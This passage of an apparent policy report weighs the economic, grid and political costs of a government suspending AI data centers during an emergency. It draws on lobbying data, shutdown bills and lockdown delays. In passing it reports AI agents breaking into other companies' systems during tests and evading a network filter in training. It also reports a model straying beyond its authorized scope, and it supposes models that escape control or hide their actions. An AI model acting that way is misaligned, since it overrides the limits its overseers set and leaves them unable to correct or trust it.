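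These add up to almost $4 trillion. The Bank of England put the hyperscalers' total at more than $4 trillion in November, according to Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026). Mint reported that the largest American banks had close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology firms, data center developers, their financing companies and electricity utilities.

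Two weeks of lost revenue is small compared with these commitments. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $370 million a day, so they would lose about $5 billion if all their models stopped everywhere for two weeks. Most hyperscalers have high credit ratings and could absorb a delayed payment from a developer, but a small data center company with one tenant and little cash might default.

The loss could become much larger if lenders came to see suspensions as a regular risk. If they charged one extra percentage point of interest on $680 billion of new debt, borrowers would pay another $6.8 billion a year until they repaid the debt. That is more than the two developers would lose in sales during the suspension. A government could limit this effect by publishing in advance the conditions for ordering a suspension and the rules for ending it, since lenders charge more for a risk they can't assess.

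Chipmakers have also guaranteed the future resale value of some chips used as collateral for loans. If buyers feared another suspension, those chips would sell for less, and the chipmakers would have to cover the difference while their own sales were falling. Some chipmakers and cloud companies also invest in the AI firms that buy from them, so a fall in those firms' value would reduce both the suppliers' sales and the value of their investments.

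The length of a suspension matters more for chips than for buildings, because chips become outdated sooner. If a chip can earn money for four years, a two-week suspension uses up about 1% of that time and a six-month suspension about 12%. The Bank of England warns that much of the debt behind AI runs for more than ten years, while new chips can quickly make the buildings obsolete too. A long suspension would leave owners with the same debt and fewer useful years to repay it.

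A suspension could bankrupt a data center company if it came when the company needed a new loan, even if the company could have survived the same order a year earlier. The rating agency Moody's has warned that weaker borrowers may struggle to replace loans that fall due between 2027 and 2029, according to iAfrica's *US Federal Reserve Names AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk*. The article also reports that companies had already shelved some bond sales after the autumn's fall in AI shares.

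### Share prices and household wealth

Share prices would react within minutes, or when the exchange reopened if a full suspension had closed it. In its July report, the Bank of England estimates that AI companies make up about half the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, up from about a quarter in 2022. The S&P 500 makes up about half the value of the world's listed shares.

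The Federal Reserve's May 2026 *Financial Stability Report* valued all publicly traded American shares at $83 trillion at the end of 2025. A 10% fall would erase about $8 trillion. If American households bore $5 trillion of that loss and cut their annual spending by three cents for every dollar lost, they would spend $150 billion less a year, or about half a percent of US GDP. Three cents is within the range economists commonly use.

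An official should count this fall in spending, rather than the $8 trillion, as a cost of the suspension. Share prices reflect the profits investors expect companies to make. If prices fall because a suspension will reduce those profits, adding the drop in share value to the lost output counts much of the same loss twice. Share prices may also recover within weeks if the alarm proves false, but a restaurant that closed for lack of customers may not reopen.

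In a comparable fall in November 2026, Nasdaq companies lost more than $4 trillion of value in one week, then recovered part of it, according to World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*. The Bank of England found limited effects on other markets, though it thought some hedge funds had made the price swings larger by reducing their borrowing. Hedge funds that buy shares with borrowed money may have to sell when prices fall, which pushes prices down further.

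The Bank has also modeled a much worse case, in which investors lose faith in AI's profits and American share prices fall 45% over six quarters. Interest rates on corporate debt rise by 3.5 percentage points relative to safe government bonds, and British GDP falls by 2.2%. About half of that fall comes from higher corporate borrowing costs and about a third from lower share prices. The Bank judged that British banks could withstand this scenario.

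For the invented country, a fall of 2.2% would be $22 billion, three times the cost of the fourteen-day full suspension. A brief order by a small country probably wouldn't cause such a fall, since most AI companies' income would continue. A long American order could, particularly if nobody knew when it would end.

Some of the fall in share prices after a suspension would happen even without the order. If a developer announced that it had lost control of a model, investors would mark down AI companies whether or not the government shut down any data centers. Officials should therefore compare share prices after a suspension with what they would have been after the same announcement without one. The difference could be small, or even positive if the order reassured investors, but nobody can observe it directly.

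### What pauses in training cost

AI developers paused some of their own training in 2026, a narrower step than suspending a nation's data centers, after their agents had broken into other companies' systems during tests. Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In this kind of training, a model practices tasks and software adjusts it according to how well it does. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

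Neither company appears to have published the cost of the August pause. Customers kept using the existing models, and OpenAI began releasing its next model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. By the end of that month OpenAI's revenue was running at nearly $70 billion a year, so any sales lost to the pause were too small to see from outside.

By a rough calculation, pausing training would cost a developer much less than suspending service to customers. Suppose a developer trains on $50 billion of chips and buildings that last five years. These lose about $27 million of value a day whether or not they run, or $384 million over two weeks. If the developer earns $70 billion a year, it would lose $2.7 billion by not serving customers for the same period, about seven times as much. Its customers would also have losses of their own. Pausing training would cost even less if the developer could use the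 idle chips to serve customers.

OpenAI imposed a broader pause in September, after an agent in a training run got around a network filter. According to the Press Trust of India, the pause covered other training and testing of the company's most capable models, and running them with tools. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. The delay may be expensive, but the test results could have caused it even without the pause.

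These companies chose what to pause and could save their work first. A government order might not let them do either, and it would also give foreign rivals time to catch up. The cost would rise with time, because developers can sell existing models for some months but eventually need better ones to keep their customers. A training stop long enough for developers to cancel chip orders would start to cause the investment losses Smith describes. But the 2026 pauses suggest that stopping training for a few weeks costs far less than stopping service, at least when the dangerous model is not already in use.

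### When data centers leave the grid together

The risk to the power grid is greatest in the first few minutes of a suspension. A grid stores very little electricity, so power stations have to match their output to demand from second to second. If many data centers stop drawing power at once, the load on the generators drops and they speed up, which raises the frequency of the current above its normal level (60 hertz in North America).

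Voltage rises too, because less power is flowing through the lines. Operators respond by reducing generation and disconnecting capacitor banks, devices that support voltage when demand is high. But some power stations may already be running at minimum output and cannot reduce it further, according to Power Magazine. If frequency or voltage rises too far, generators and other equipment disconnect to prevent damage, and the surplus power can end up causing a blackout.

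Northern Virginia's grid has twice suddenly lost a large amount of data center demand. In one case, on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a high-voltage line, and about 1,500 megawatts of demand left the grid. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, explains the sequence in *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. Automatic equipment repeatedly tried to reconnect the faulty line, causing six brief drops in voltage within 82 seconds. Many data centers count such drops and typically switch to their own backup power after three in a minute. They then stay off the grid until someone reconnects them by hand. About 1,260 megawatts of demand left at the third drop and stayed off for hours.

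NERC found that neither frequency nor voltage had reached a dangerous level during the incident, although Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off* makes it sound like a near disaster. NERC was concerned that the same thing would happen on a larger scale as more data centers connected.

That happened on 22 July 2026, when another line failed in the same area. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, reported that about 2,970 megawatts of demand disconnected first. The resulting rise in voltage then caused roughly 1,100 megawatts more to disconnect. PJM's total demand fell by about 3,800 megawatts, or 3.8%. PJM said the event again caused no significant reliability problem, but the second wave shows how the disconnection of one group of data centers can cause others to disconnect.

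| | 10 July 2024 | 22 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand lost | About 1,500 megawatts | About 3,800 megawatts |
| Highest frequency | 60.047 hertz | 60.092 hertz |
| Time to restore balance | About 4 minutes | Within 9 minutes |
| Return of data centers to the grid | After hours, for most of the demand | Within 30 minutes |

In both cases the computers kept running on backup power. In a suspension they would stop, but the grid would lose the same demand. The four largest groups of data centers served by Dominion, the local utility, can together draw about 7,300 megawatts, according to figures presented with *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026). They do not all peak at the same time, but switching them all off in the same minute could still remove nearly twice as much demand as the July 2026 event did. The danger would be greatest on a mild night, when other customers use little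 power and fewer generators can reduce their output.

A staged switch-off would avoid most of this risk. If Dominion's data centers shut down in steps of 500 megawatts, ten minutes apart, the last would be off after about two and a half hours. PJM rebalanced the grid within nine minutes after losing more than seven times as much at once, so steps of that size look manageable, though engineers would have to check the effect on local voltage. The grid operator could also turn down power stations before each step. An order that only set a midnight deadline might lead many data centers to shut down at once, because every owner would have a reason to keep selling until the last minute.

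Staging delays the order, and two and a half hours could matter if the alarm is true. Officials could shut down the suspected machines first and unrelated sites later. They would still have to warn the grid operator before using software to stop a large model, because power demand also drops sharply when thousands of AI chips go idle at once.

Data centers need to return gradually too. NERC recommends that grid operators' agreements with large customers limit how fast those customers connect or reconnect, because a sudden return leaves the grid short of power. A limit of 500 megawatts every ten minutes would add only hours to a restart that could take days for other reasons.

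American rules do not yet require any of this. In January, NERC (2026) announced a second review, which examined similar drops in demand at cryptocurrency mines. On 16 July, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to write the first enforceable standards for large computing sites by the end of the year. Requirements to stay connected through brief voltage disturbances should follow in 2027, according to Wharton. These requirements would prevent accidents like the ones in Virginia but would not apply to a deliberate shutdown.

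NERC's draft rules would also require owners and operators of computing sites of 50 megawatts or more to register if the sites connect to high-voltage lines. Officials planning a staged shutdown would then have a list of whom to contact. But the draft definition puts AI, ordinary software and cryptocurrency mining in one category, so officials could not tell from the register alone which sites an AI-chip suspension should cover.

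## Pressure from operators and reactions of voters

A minister warned about an AI model will probably hear from the companies that run it before most citizens know about the warning. The companies can say within hours what a suspension would cost them, while the people a suspension would protect can't organize that quickly and respond later, when they vote.

### Why a few firms have so much influence

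In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that a small group with a lot at stake organizes more easily than a large group whose members each have little at stake. Suppose the invented country has 20 million residents and an AI-chip suspension would prevent an expected $10 billion of harm. That is $500 per resident, too little for anyone to hire a lobbyist. A developer that would lose $100 million has good reason to spend $1 million on lawyers and have its chief executive call the minister. Only the developer lobbies, even though the suspension's expected benefit is a hundred times the developer's loss.

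The developer's losses begin as soon as the order takes effect, and its accountants can measure them. If the suspension works, the harm it was meant to prevent doesn't occur, so nobody can identify the people it saved.

Officials also depend on operators to tell them which machines run the model, whether staff can still control it, and what else would stop if those machines were shut off. Private firms control nearly every step short of cutting the electricity, and the government needs their engineers to carry out an order. An operator can therefore delay an order by answering questions slowly, without refusing it.

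Opposition is likely to be weakest against the narrowest order and much stronger against wider ones. In a model suspension, the developer's rivals gain customers and have little reason to object. In an AI-chip suspension, the rivals lose sales too, so all the developers have reason to oppose it together. A full suspension also draws opposition from ordinary cloud companies and their largest customers, including banks.

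A cloud company that hosts another firm's model would rather lose that customer than have its whole data center suspended, so it has a reason to help officials find the suspect machines. Officials should talk to it separately from the model's developer.

### What operators know

The best argument for listening to operators is that they know which services a halt would disrupt. After the Daejeon fire, South Korean officials at first miscounted even their own systems. Officials who drafted a suspension order for private data centers without the operators' help would almost certainly shut down services that could safely have stayed on, perhaps including a hospital's records.

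Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a kill switch could cause "uncertainty, disruption, and economic harm" if officials triggered it too aggressively or without clear standards. He did not argue against having one, and thought clear rules could make companies more willing to invest in AI, because uncertainty often deters them more than regulation does.

Operators may also be right that an alarm is false or exaggerated, as Anthropic argued about Fable 5. But officials can check some of the operators' claims much more easily than others. If a cloud company says a suspension would cut off 40 hospitals, it can name them, and an official can call a few to ask how long they could work on paper. A developer's claim that its model is still under control is harder to check, because the only evidence may be the developer's own logs. The developer is also the firm that loses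 most if officials don't believe it. And if the model has learned to hide its actions, the developer may sincerely believe it is under control when it isn't.

Before an emergency, officials could ask operators to list their critical customers, the time a safe shutdown takes and the machines they can stop separately. During the emergency, they could give operators an hour or two to request specific exemptions while the shutdown of the suspected machines went ahead. Officials can use a request to keep a particular dialysis clinic's servers running to narrow the order, whereas a general warning that hospitals will suffer mostly delays it.

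### Lobbying

Federal filings show how much large technology companies spent on lobbying in Washington between July and September 2026.

| Company | Federal lobbying, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | $5.9 million |
| Apple | $3.1 million |
| Nvidia | $2.15 million |
| Anthropic | $2.11 million |
| OpenAI | $1.53 million |

Meta's figure comes from Gold (2026), *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, and Apple's from UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*. UA.News also reports that Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter and Microsoft at least $2 million. The other three figures come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). They add up to $5.79 million, less than the $7.5 million in Infobae's headline, a total from the watchdog group Project On Government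 Oversight. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting, since Nvidia reports under a tax-code definition of lobbying and OpenAI and Anthropic report under the lobbying law.

AI developers still spend less on lobbying than the older technology companies, but their spending is growing faster. According to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million in the first half of 2026 and Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in earlier years. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted $20 million in first-quarter spending by 11 technology companies and their trade associations.

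These sums are tiny compared with what a suspension would cost the same firms. OpenAI takes in about $133,000 a minute, so its lobbying for the quarter cost about 12 minutes of revenue. If its lobbyists could delay a suspension of its models by an hour, the revenue it kept would pay for more than a year of lobbying at that rate.

The lobbying totals don't show what firms think of shutdown powers. Anthropic's filing covered children's online safety, chip exports, an executive order renaming AI "superintelligence" and a bill to make data centers pay for their own electricity. OpenAI's included cybersecurity tests, safety oversight and antitrust protection for companies that share information. Neither Infobae nor UA.News mentions a shutdown bill among the topics. Ordinary lobbying still helps in an emergency, because a company that has talked to officials for years already knows which ones to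 contact.

Data center owners also have a trade association, the Data Center Coalition, whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. It usually deals with issues like electricity rates and permits, but it would be an obvious channel for the whole industry's objections to a full suspension.

### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their backers also spent heavily on the midterm elections, mostly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. The two main networks were Leading the Future, which favored light regulation and had backing from OpenAI's president and some of the company's investors, and Public First, which favored stricter rules and had support from people linked to Anthropic.

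Together the networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries but only about $8.5 million before the general election, according to an Intercept investigation summarized in Arab48's *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي تضخ ملايين الدولارات للتأثير في انتخابات الكونغرس الأميركي* (2026). One New York primary attracted $21.3 million in spending for and against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written an AI bill. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. The company gave millions more to a related nonprofit, on condition that the nonprofit did not spend the money on elections.

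Public First's spending shows that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI, exaggerated when he told Infobae that "all the money" was on the side of no regulation. Still, Elon Musk, who founded the AI developer xAI, contributed much more than both networks combined. He spent $474 million on Republicans, conservative groups and pro-AI candidates, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). Much of that was ordinary party spending, so it is a poor measure of the AI industry's campaign.

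Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reported that industry-funded super PACs favoring faster AI development struggled to win races. In a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters that Arab48 cites, about three quarters said that support from an AI super PAC would make them less likely to back a candidate. Operators may still have influence in an emergency even if their candidates lose, because a minister deciding overnight whether to suspend a model doesn't hold a vote first.

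### Positions on shutdown powers

Firms have taken positions on legal shutdown requirements since at least 2024, when California's legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to remain able to completely shut down any model that cost more than $100 million to train. Some critics objected that a developer who had published a model's weights could not shut down copies running on other people's machines, and legislators limited the duty to machines under the developer's control.

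OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down, and argued that the federal government should set such rules. Anthropic asked for changes and, after legislators made some of them, said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 because it applied only to the largest models, whether or not anyone used them for risky purposes. The law California passed a year later kept the duty to report incidents but had no shutdown requirement.

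The AI Kill Switch Act, which came before Congress in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Two AI-safety groups, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Alliance for Secure AI, praised it, Roll Call reported. Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026). In June, its co-founder Jack Clark had told the BBC that the company wanted more government involvement and a way to brake AI development. Anthropic objected to the export controls on its own models that same month, so a firm that supports a shutdown power in general may still fight an order against its own product.

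In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, doubted that officials could use the act quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. He also warned that firms might meet the government's minimum standard and stop competing on safety. His doubt about speed is reasonable for an attack that lasts minutes, but it applies less to a model that its developer has been unable to control for several days.

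On 16 September, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the Senate for unanimous consent to advance a different bill, his AI Emergency Button Act. It would require a kill switch in advanced models sold in the United States but let the company decide when to use it. Unanimous consent skips the usual stages but fails if a single senator objects, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks. Kennedy replied that another study could cause more delay.

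The bill never came to a vote in the Senate, although headlines said the Senate had blocked it. The reports on Paul's objection do not connect it to lobbying, so the objection is better evidence of how easily one person can stop a hurried bill than of industry influence.

| Bill | Who could order a shutdown | Outcome by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Mainly the developer, which had to keep the ability | Vetoed by the governor |
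| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | In a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Its Democratic sponsor is rewriting it |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | One senator's objection stopped the fast-track attempt |

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's work on a model, including internal use, if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, it would therefore allow an order before an incident.

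Both House bills could offer the industry relief from state regulation. Broadband Breakfast reports that the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from imposing their own new rules on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure. Ted Lieu, the sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, has asked companies whether they would rather deal with one federal regulator or 50 states. A developer might accept a federal shutdown power it expects never to face if it no longer had to follow dozens of different state laws. That bargain has become less likely because Lieu and Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsor, now want states to remain free to adopt stricter rules.

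Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called in November for the government to have authority to stop the deployment of AI models that pose a catastrophic risk, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Amodei published an essay in September urging slower AI development, and WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis agreed. President Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them.

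Developers have a commercial reason to want common rules. A developer that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, but if everyone has to slow down, it loses less and may still avoid a disaster. This suggests that developers would resist an order less if it applied to all of them equally, at least when they also believed the danger was real. But they also have an incentive to favor an order that stops only a competitor. Which motive is stronger probably depends on how frightened they are.

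Trump also called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". Under either House bill, the official who could order a shutdown would answer to the President, so that official might not use the power even if the bill became law.

### Data centers on the essential-work list

In March 2020, as American states ordered people to stay at home because of Covid-19, data center operators wanted their technicians exempted so they could replace failed disks and keep the cooling running. On 19 March, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published guidance that listed data center operators as essential workers, along with the engineers and security guards they need. The guidance was not binding, but many states adopted it in their own orders.

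The request for an exemption was sound because offices, schools and courts were moving online and so depended on data centers more than before. Data centers also need few staff for their size, so the exemption probably caused few infections.

Operators could cite the list against a full suspension, since the same agency would write the detailed rules under the AI Kill Switch Act. But the list covered an entire industry and did not separate data centers that hold hospital records from those that train AI models. In addition, no one in 2020 suspected that data centers were causing the emergency. The list is good evidence that society depends on data centers, but it is not a guide to what to do when a machine inside one is dangerous.

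### Airlines and the ash cloud

The Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull began sending ash toward Europe on 14 April 2010, and authorities closed much of the continent's airspace for about six days. Airlines canceled roughly 100,000 flights. Their trade association, IATA, put the lost revenue at $1.7 billion. Aircraft then had to avoid ash altogether, because it can melt inside a jet engine and stop it, and nobody had agreed on a safe concentration.

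Airlines flew aircraft without passengers, reported no damage, and asked governments to reopen the airspace. IATA complained that governments had relied on computer forecasts of where the ash would go and had not assessed the actual risk. On 20 April, after talks with engine makers, Britain's regulator allowed flights where the forecast concentration was below 2 milligrams per cubic meter. Most of Europe's airspace reopened over the next day or so, and no airliner crashed because of the ash.

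The airlines were right that the old rule was too strict, but their test flights were weak evidence. A few aircraft passing through thin ash did not show what thousands would meet over the following week. Finnish fighter jets that flew early in the eruption came back with ash melted in their engines. Gislason and colleagues (2011) later examined ash from the first days and found it especially sharp and abrasive, which supports the initial decision to close the airspace.

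The closure probably lasted longer than necessary because regulators were still working out a safe limit while aircraft were grounded. A government that suspends data centers before deciding what evidence would let them restart could have the same problem. It would also lack neutral experts comparable to the engine makers, who knew the equipment and would have shared the blame for a crash.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

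A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and killed 189 people. Another crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019 and killed 157. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and European regulators followed on 12 March. That day Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, called Trump and assured him that the aircraft was safe, according to press reports. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), said it had found no basis for grounding the aircraft.

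The FAA changed its position on 13 March, after satellite data and wreckage evidence linked the two crashes, and grounded the aircraft for 20 months. Boeing's assurance turned out to be wrong. In both crashes, flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to false readings from one sensor.

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX two days after China did, which did no visible harm because no other MAX crashed in that time. The harmful delay was the four months after the Indonesian crash, when the FAA let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a software fix. An FAA analysis from that period estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA had relied on Boeing for the information it needed to judge the plane, and in 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the original software.

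Three cases are too few to establish a general rule, but they are consistent with companies' claims being more reliable when officials can check them. The data center operators were right about what a stoppage would break, which outsiders could easily see. Boeing was wrong about the safety of its product, which outsiders could not inspect. The airlines were partly right about safety, and regulators accepted their case once the engine makers had agreed to a limit.

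### What voters reward

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compares county results in US presidential elections with federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on relief. It gained nothing measurable from spending on preparedness, although the paper estimates that each dollar spent on it prevented about $15 of future damage.

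Voters can't see the disaster that a successful suspension prevents, as with other kinds of disaster preparedness. Suspension may be worse for the government, since few people notice money spent on flood defenses but everyone would notice two weeks without card payments. Voters might punish the government for the disruption without giving it credit for the benefit. A government that waited until an AI system had done visible harm, and then paid generous compensation, could do better with voters than one that had prevented the harm.

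The finding also suggests that relief could make a suspension less unpopular. If the government distributed cash or paid the wages that banks could not transfer, voters might reward it even if they never believed the alarm. However, the study covers floods, storms and similar events, which the government does not cause. People may be less grateful for help with a problem that the government created.

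### The midterm elections of November 2026

Data centers were a major issue in the US midterm elections on 3 November 2026. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, cites an NBC News exit poll in which 23% of voters called AI and data centers crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. The economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy ranked higher. In the same poll, 76% said they would oppose a new data center in their community.

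Other polls found slightly less opposition. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* describes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65% were opposed, including 52% of Republicans. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* reports that the Pew Research Center found six in ten adults would be uncomfortable with a new data center in their area and 58% disliked politicians who supported building them nearby.

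The local ballot measures were even more one-sided, but sources disagree on how many there were. The best figure is 41, from Bonatesta's (2026) *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot*, which sorted the measures by type for the election website Ballotpedia. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* gave the same total after officials had counted all the votes. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* gave an election-night count of 45, and Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* cited another tracker's count of 46. These higher counts may include related questions, such as votes to remove local politicians who had supported data centers.

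Voters took the restrictive side on 40 of the 41 ballot measures, approving 27 that limited or opposed development and defeating 13 that favored it. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for large projects. Of the 27 approved measures, five were full bans, 12 were partial bans, three were six-month pauses, and the rest included zoning rules and non-binding statements. The New Republic's headline, *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban*, therefore overstates the result.

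Democrats won both houses of Congress, but it is hard to tell how much of that was due to data centers. The August survey found that opponents of data centers were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after adjusting for party, ideology and demographics, but this is a correlation from one survey. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, lost after turning against new data centers himself, though his opponent told voters that Abbott's pause on permits existed "in name only".

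Operators noticed the opposition well before election day. OpenAI was courting local officials, and Meta announced a $1 billion fund for teachers, police and fire departments in places where it owns or plans data centers, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Politicians noticed too, but a bill on data centers and electricity costs failed to advance in the Senate on 30 September, with 57 of the 60 votes it needed, according to Associated Press' *Data Center Bill Falls Short in Senate as Lawmakers Take Final Votes* (2026). Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a different bill that included protections for electricity customers.

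### New buildings and existing services

The ballot measures dealt with development, so these results don't show that the public would welcome an order to switch data centers off. Projects that already have permits or are under construction in Ohio will largely go ahead, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that more than 300 local bans across the country have delayed only three developments.

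People who oppose a new data center give up very little. They would bear the noise, the water use and perhaps higher electricity bills, while the computing would serve customers anywhere. If the company builds somewhere else, their bank and phone still work. A two-week suspension would give neighbors a break from the noise, but everyone would lose services, so people who campaigned against a new data center can still be angry about a suspension.

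The reasons people gave in the August survey fit this explanation. Answering in their own words, 28% mentioned environmental damage, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of electricity or water. Only 13% expressed a general distrust of AI and its industry, the one common reason that would also apply to switching off a model. Many ballot measures applied only to sites that draw more than about 25 megawatts. The National Law Review's lawyers say that such a threshold allows what the public thinks of as a normal data center and blocks the giant campuses.

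Some data center owners might profit from voters' anger. If towns stop new construction, owners of existing data centers face less competition and can charge higher rents. They may therefore accept a building ban but would fight a suspension.

Most voters think AI does more harm than good, and those voters tend to oppose data centers in their community, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections*. Some winning candidates campaigned on both issues. William Lawrence, elected to the House from Michigan, opposed local data centers and called for a pause in AI development.

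A model suspension might therefore be fairly popular, since it would stop a technology many people already distrust while leaving card payments and medical records working. Support for a full suspension would probably fall quickly once those services failed. A pollster could test this by asking people how many days without card payments they would accept if the government said an AI system had escaped control. Until someone does, the public's response to pandemic lockdowns is a better guide than these votes, because lockdowns also took away things people were already using.

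## What delayed pandemic lockdowns show

In the spring of 2020, governments had to decide whether to impose lockdowns against a threat that most of their citizens had not yet seen. Some locked down early and others waited, and researchers have since tried to estimate the harm caused by waiting. No AI incident offers comparable data, so the pandemic is the best available evidence on delay, though it resembles a data center suspension in only some respects.

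### The arithmetic of a week

A new virus spreads exponentially at first: infected people each infect several others, so the number of infections keeps doubling at a roughly constant interval. If a lockdown stops the growth whenever it begins, waiting multiplies infections by

2^(length of the delay ÷ doubling time)

Neil Ferguson, an Imperial College London epidemiologist whose modeling influenced British policy, said Britain's epidemic had been doubling every three to four days before the lockdown, according to The Independent's *Coronavirus*.

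| Doubling time | Effect of a week's delay on infections |
|---|---|
| 2 days | 11 times as many |
| 3 days | 5 times as many |
| 4 days | 3.4 times as many |
| 7 days | Twice as many |
| 30 days | 1.2 times as many |

Deaths are the evidence most likely to persuade a government, but they come weeks after the infections. Suppose 1% of infected people die, three weeks after catching the virus, and daily infections double every three days. If one person dies today, 100 people caught the virus on the day that person did. Daily infections have since doubled seven times, to about 12,800. About 62,000 people have now been infected and about five of them have died, but about 615 more will die even if the virus stops spreading tonight.

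### What British ministers knew in March 2020

Heather Hallett, a retired judge, chairs Britain's public inquiry into the pandemic. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) summarizes her verdict on the UK's four governments as "too little, too late". Her *Module 2 Report* calls February 2020 "a lost month". Scientific advisers had learned that the virus was causing far more serious illness in China than official reports showed, and that it had spread abroad. All four governments knew of a reasonable worst-case scenario in which up to 80% of the population would catch it.

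On 7 March the prime minister, Boris Johnson, exchanged encouraging messages with his health secretary and went to a rugby match, according to BBC News' *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story*. The government planned to isolate early cases and trace their contacts, and later to slow the spread enough for hospitals to cope. By 13 March it was clear that there were several times more cases than officials had estimated and that this plan could overwhelm the hospitals, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*. "WE ARE NOT READY," a Downing Street official wrote in his notepad that day. A whiteboard in the prime minister's office that weekend showed more than 100,000 people dying in hospital corridors if the government did nothing.

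On 16 March the government advised people to avoid non-essential contact and work from home. It closed schools, pubs and restaurants later that week, and ordered people to stay at home on 23 March, ten days after it became clear that the first plan was failing.

The inquiry's evidence gives several reasons for the delay. Britain tested too few people to see how far the virus had spread, and the health department gave misleading assurances about how well prepared the country was. Ferguson told members of parliament that advisers had underestimated how far the epidemic had gone, according to Science Business in *Report on March 12 warned of up to 250,000 deaths*. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that many people in government had not grasped what exponential growth would mean. A witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) also attributes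 the delay to a fear of "behavioural fatigue", the idea that people would tire of restrictions and so should not face them too soon.

Economic cost is not prominent among these reasons, but it mattered more that autumn. Scientists urged a short "circuit breaker" lockdown. But in a handwritten note from late October, quoted by BBC News, Johnson asked what the government gained by shrinking the economy when it could not tell how often it would have to do so again. England's second lockdown began on 5 November. Hallett concludes that a circuit breaker in late September or early October might have shortened it or made it unnecessary. The Welsh government also waited. It was advised on 5 October to tighten restrictions but did not start its two-week closure until 23 October.

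The autumn delay is a more worrying precedent than the March one for a government considering a costly suspension. By autumn, ministers knew about exponential growth and had much better data. But they also knew how much damage a lockdown did, and that seems to have made them slower to order another.

### What one week cost

The inquiry says the lockdown should have started a week earlier. According to the modeling it relied on, England would then have had about 23,000 fewer deaths by 1 July, a reduction of 48%.

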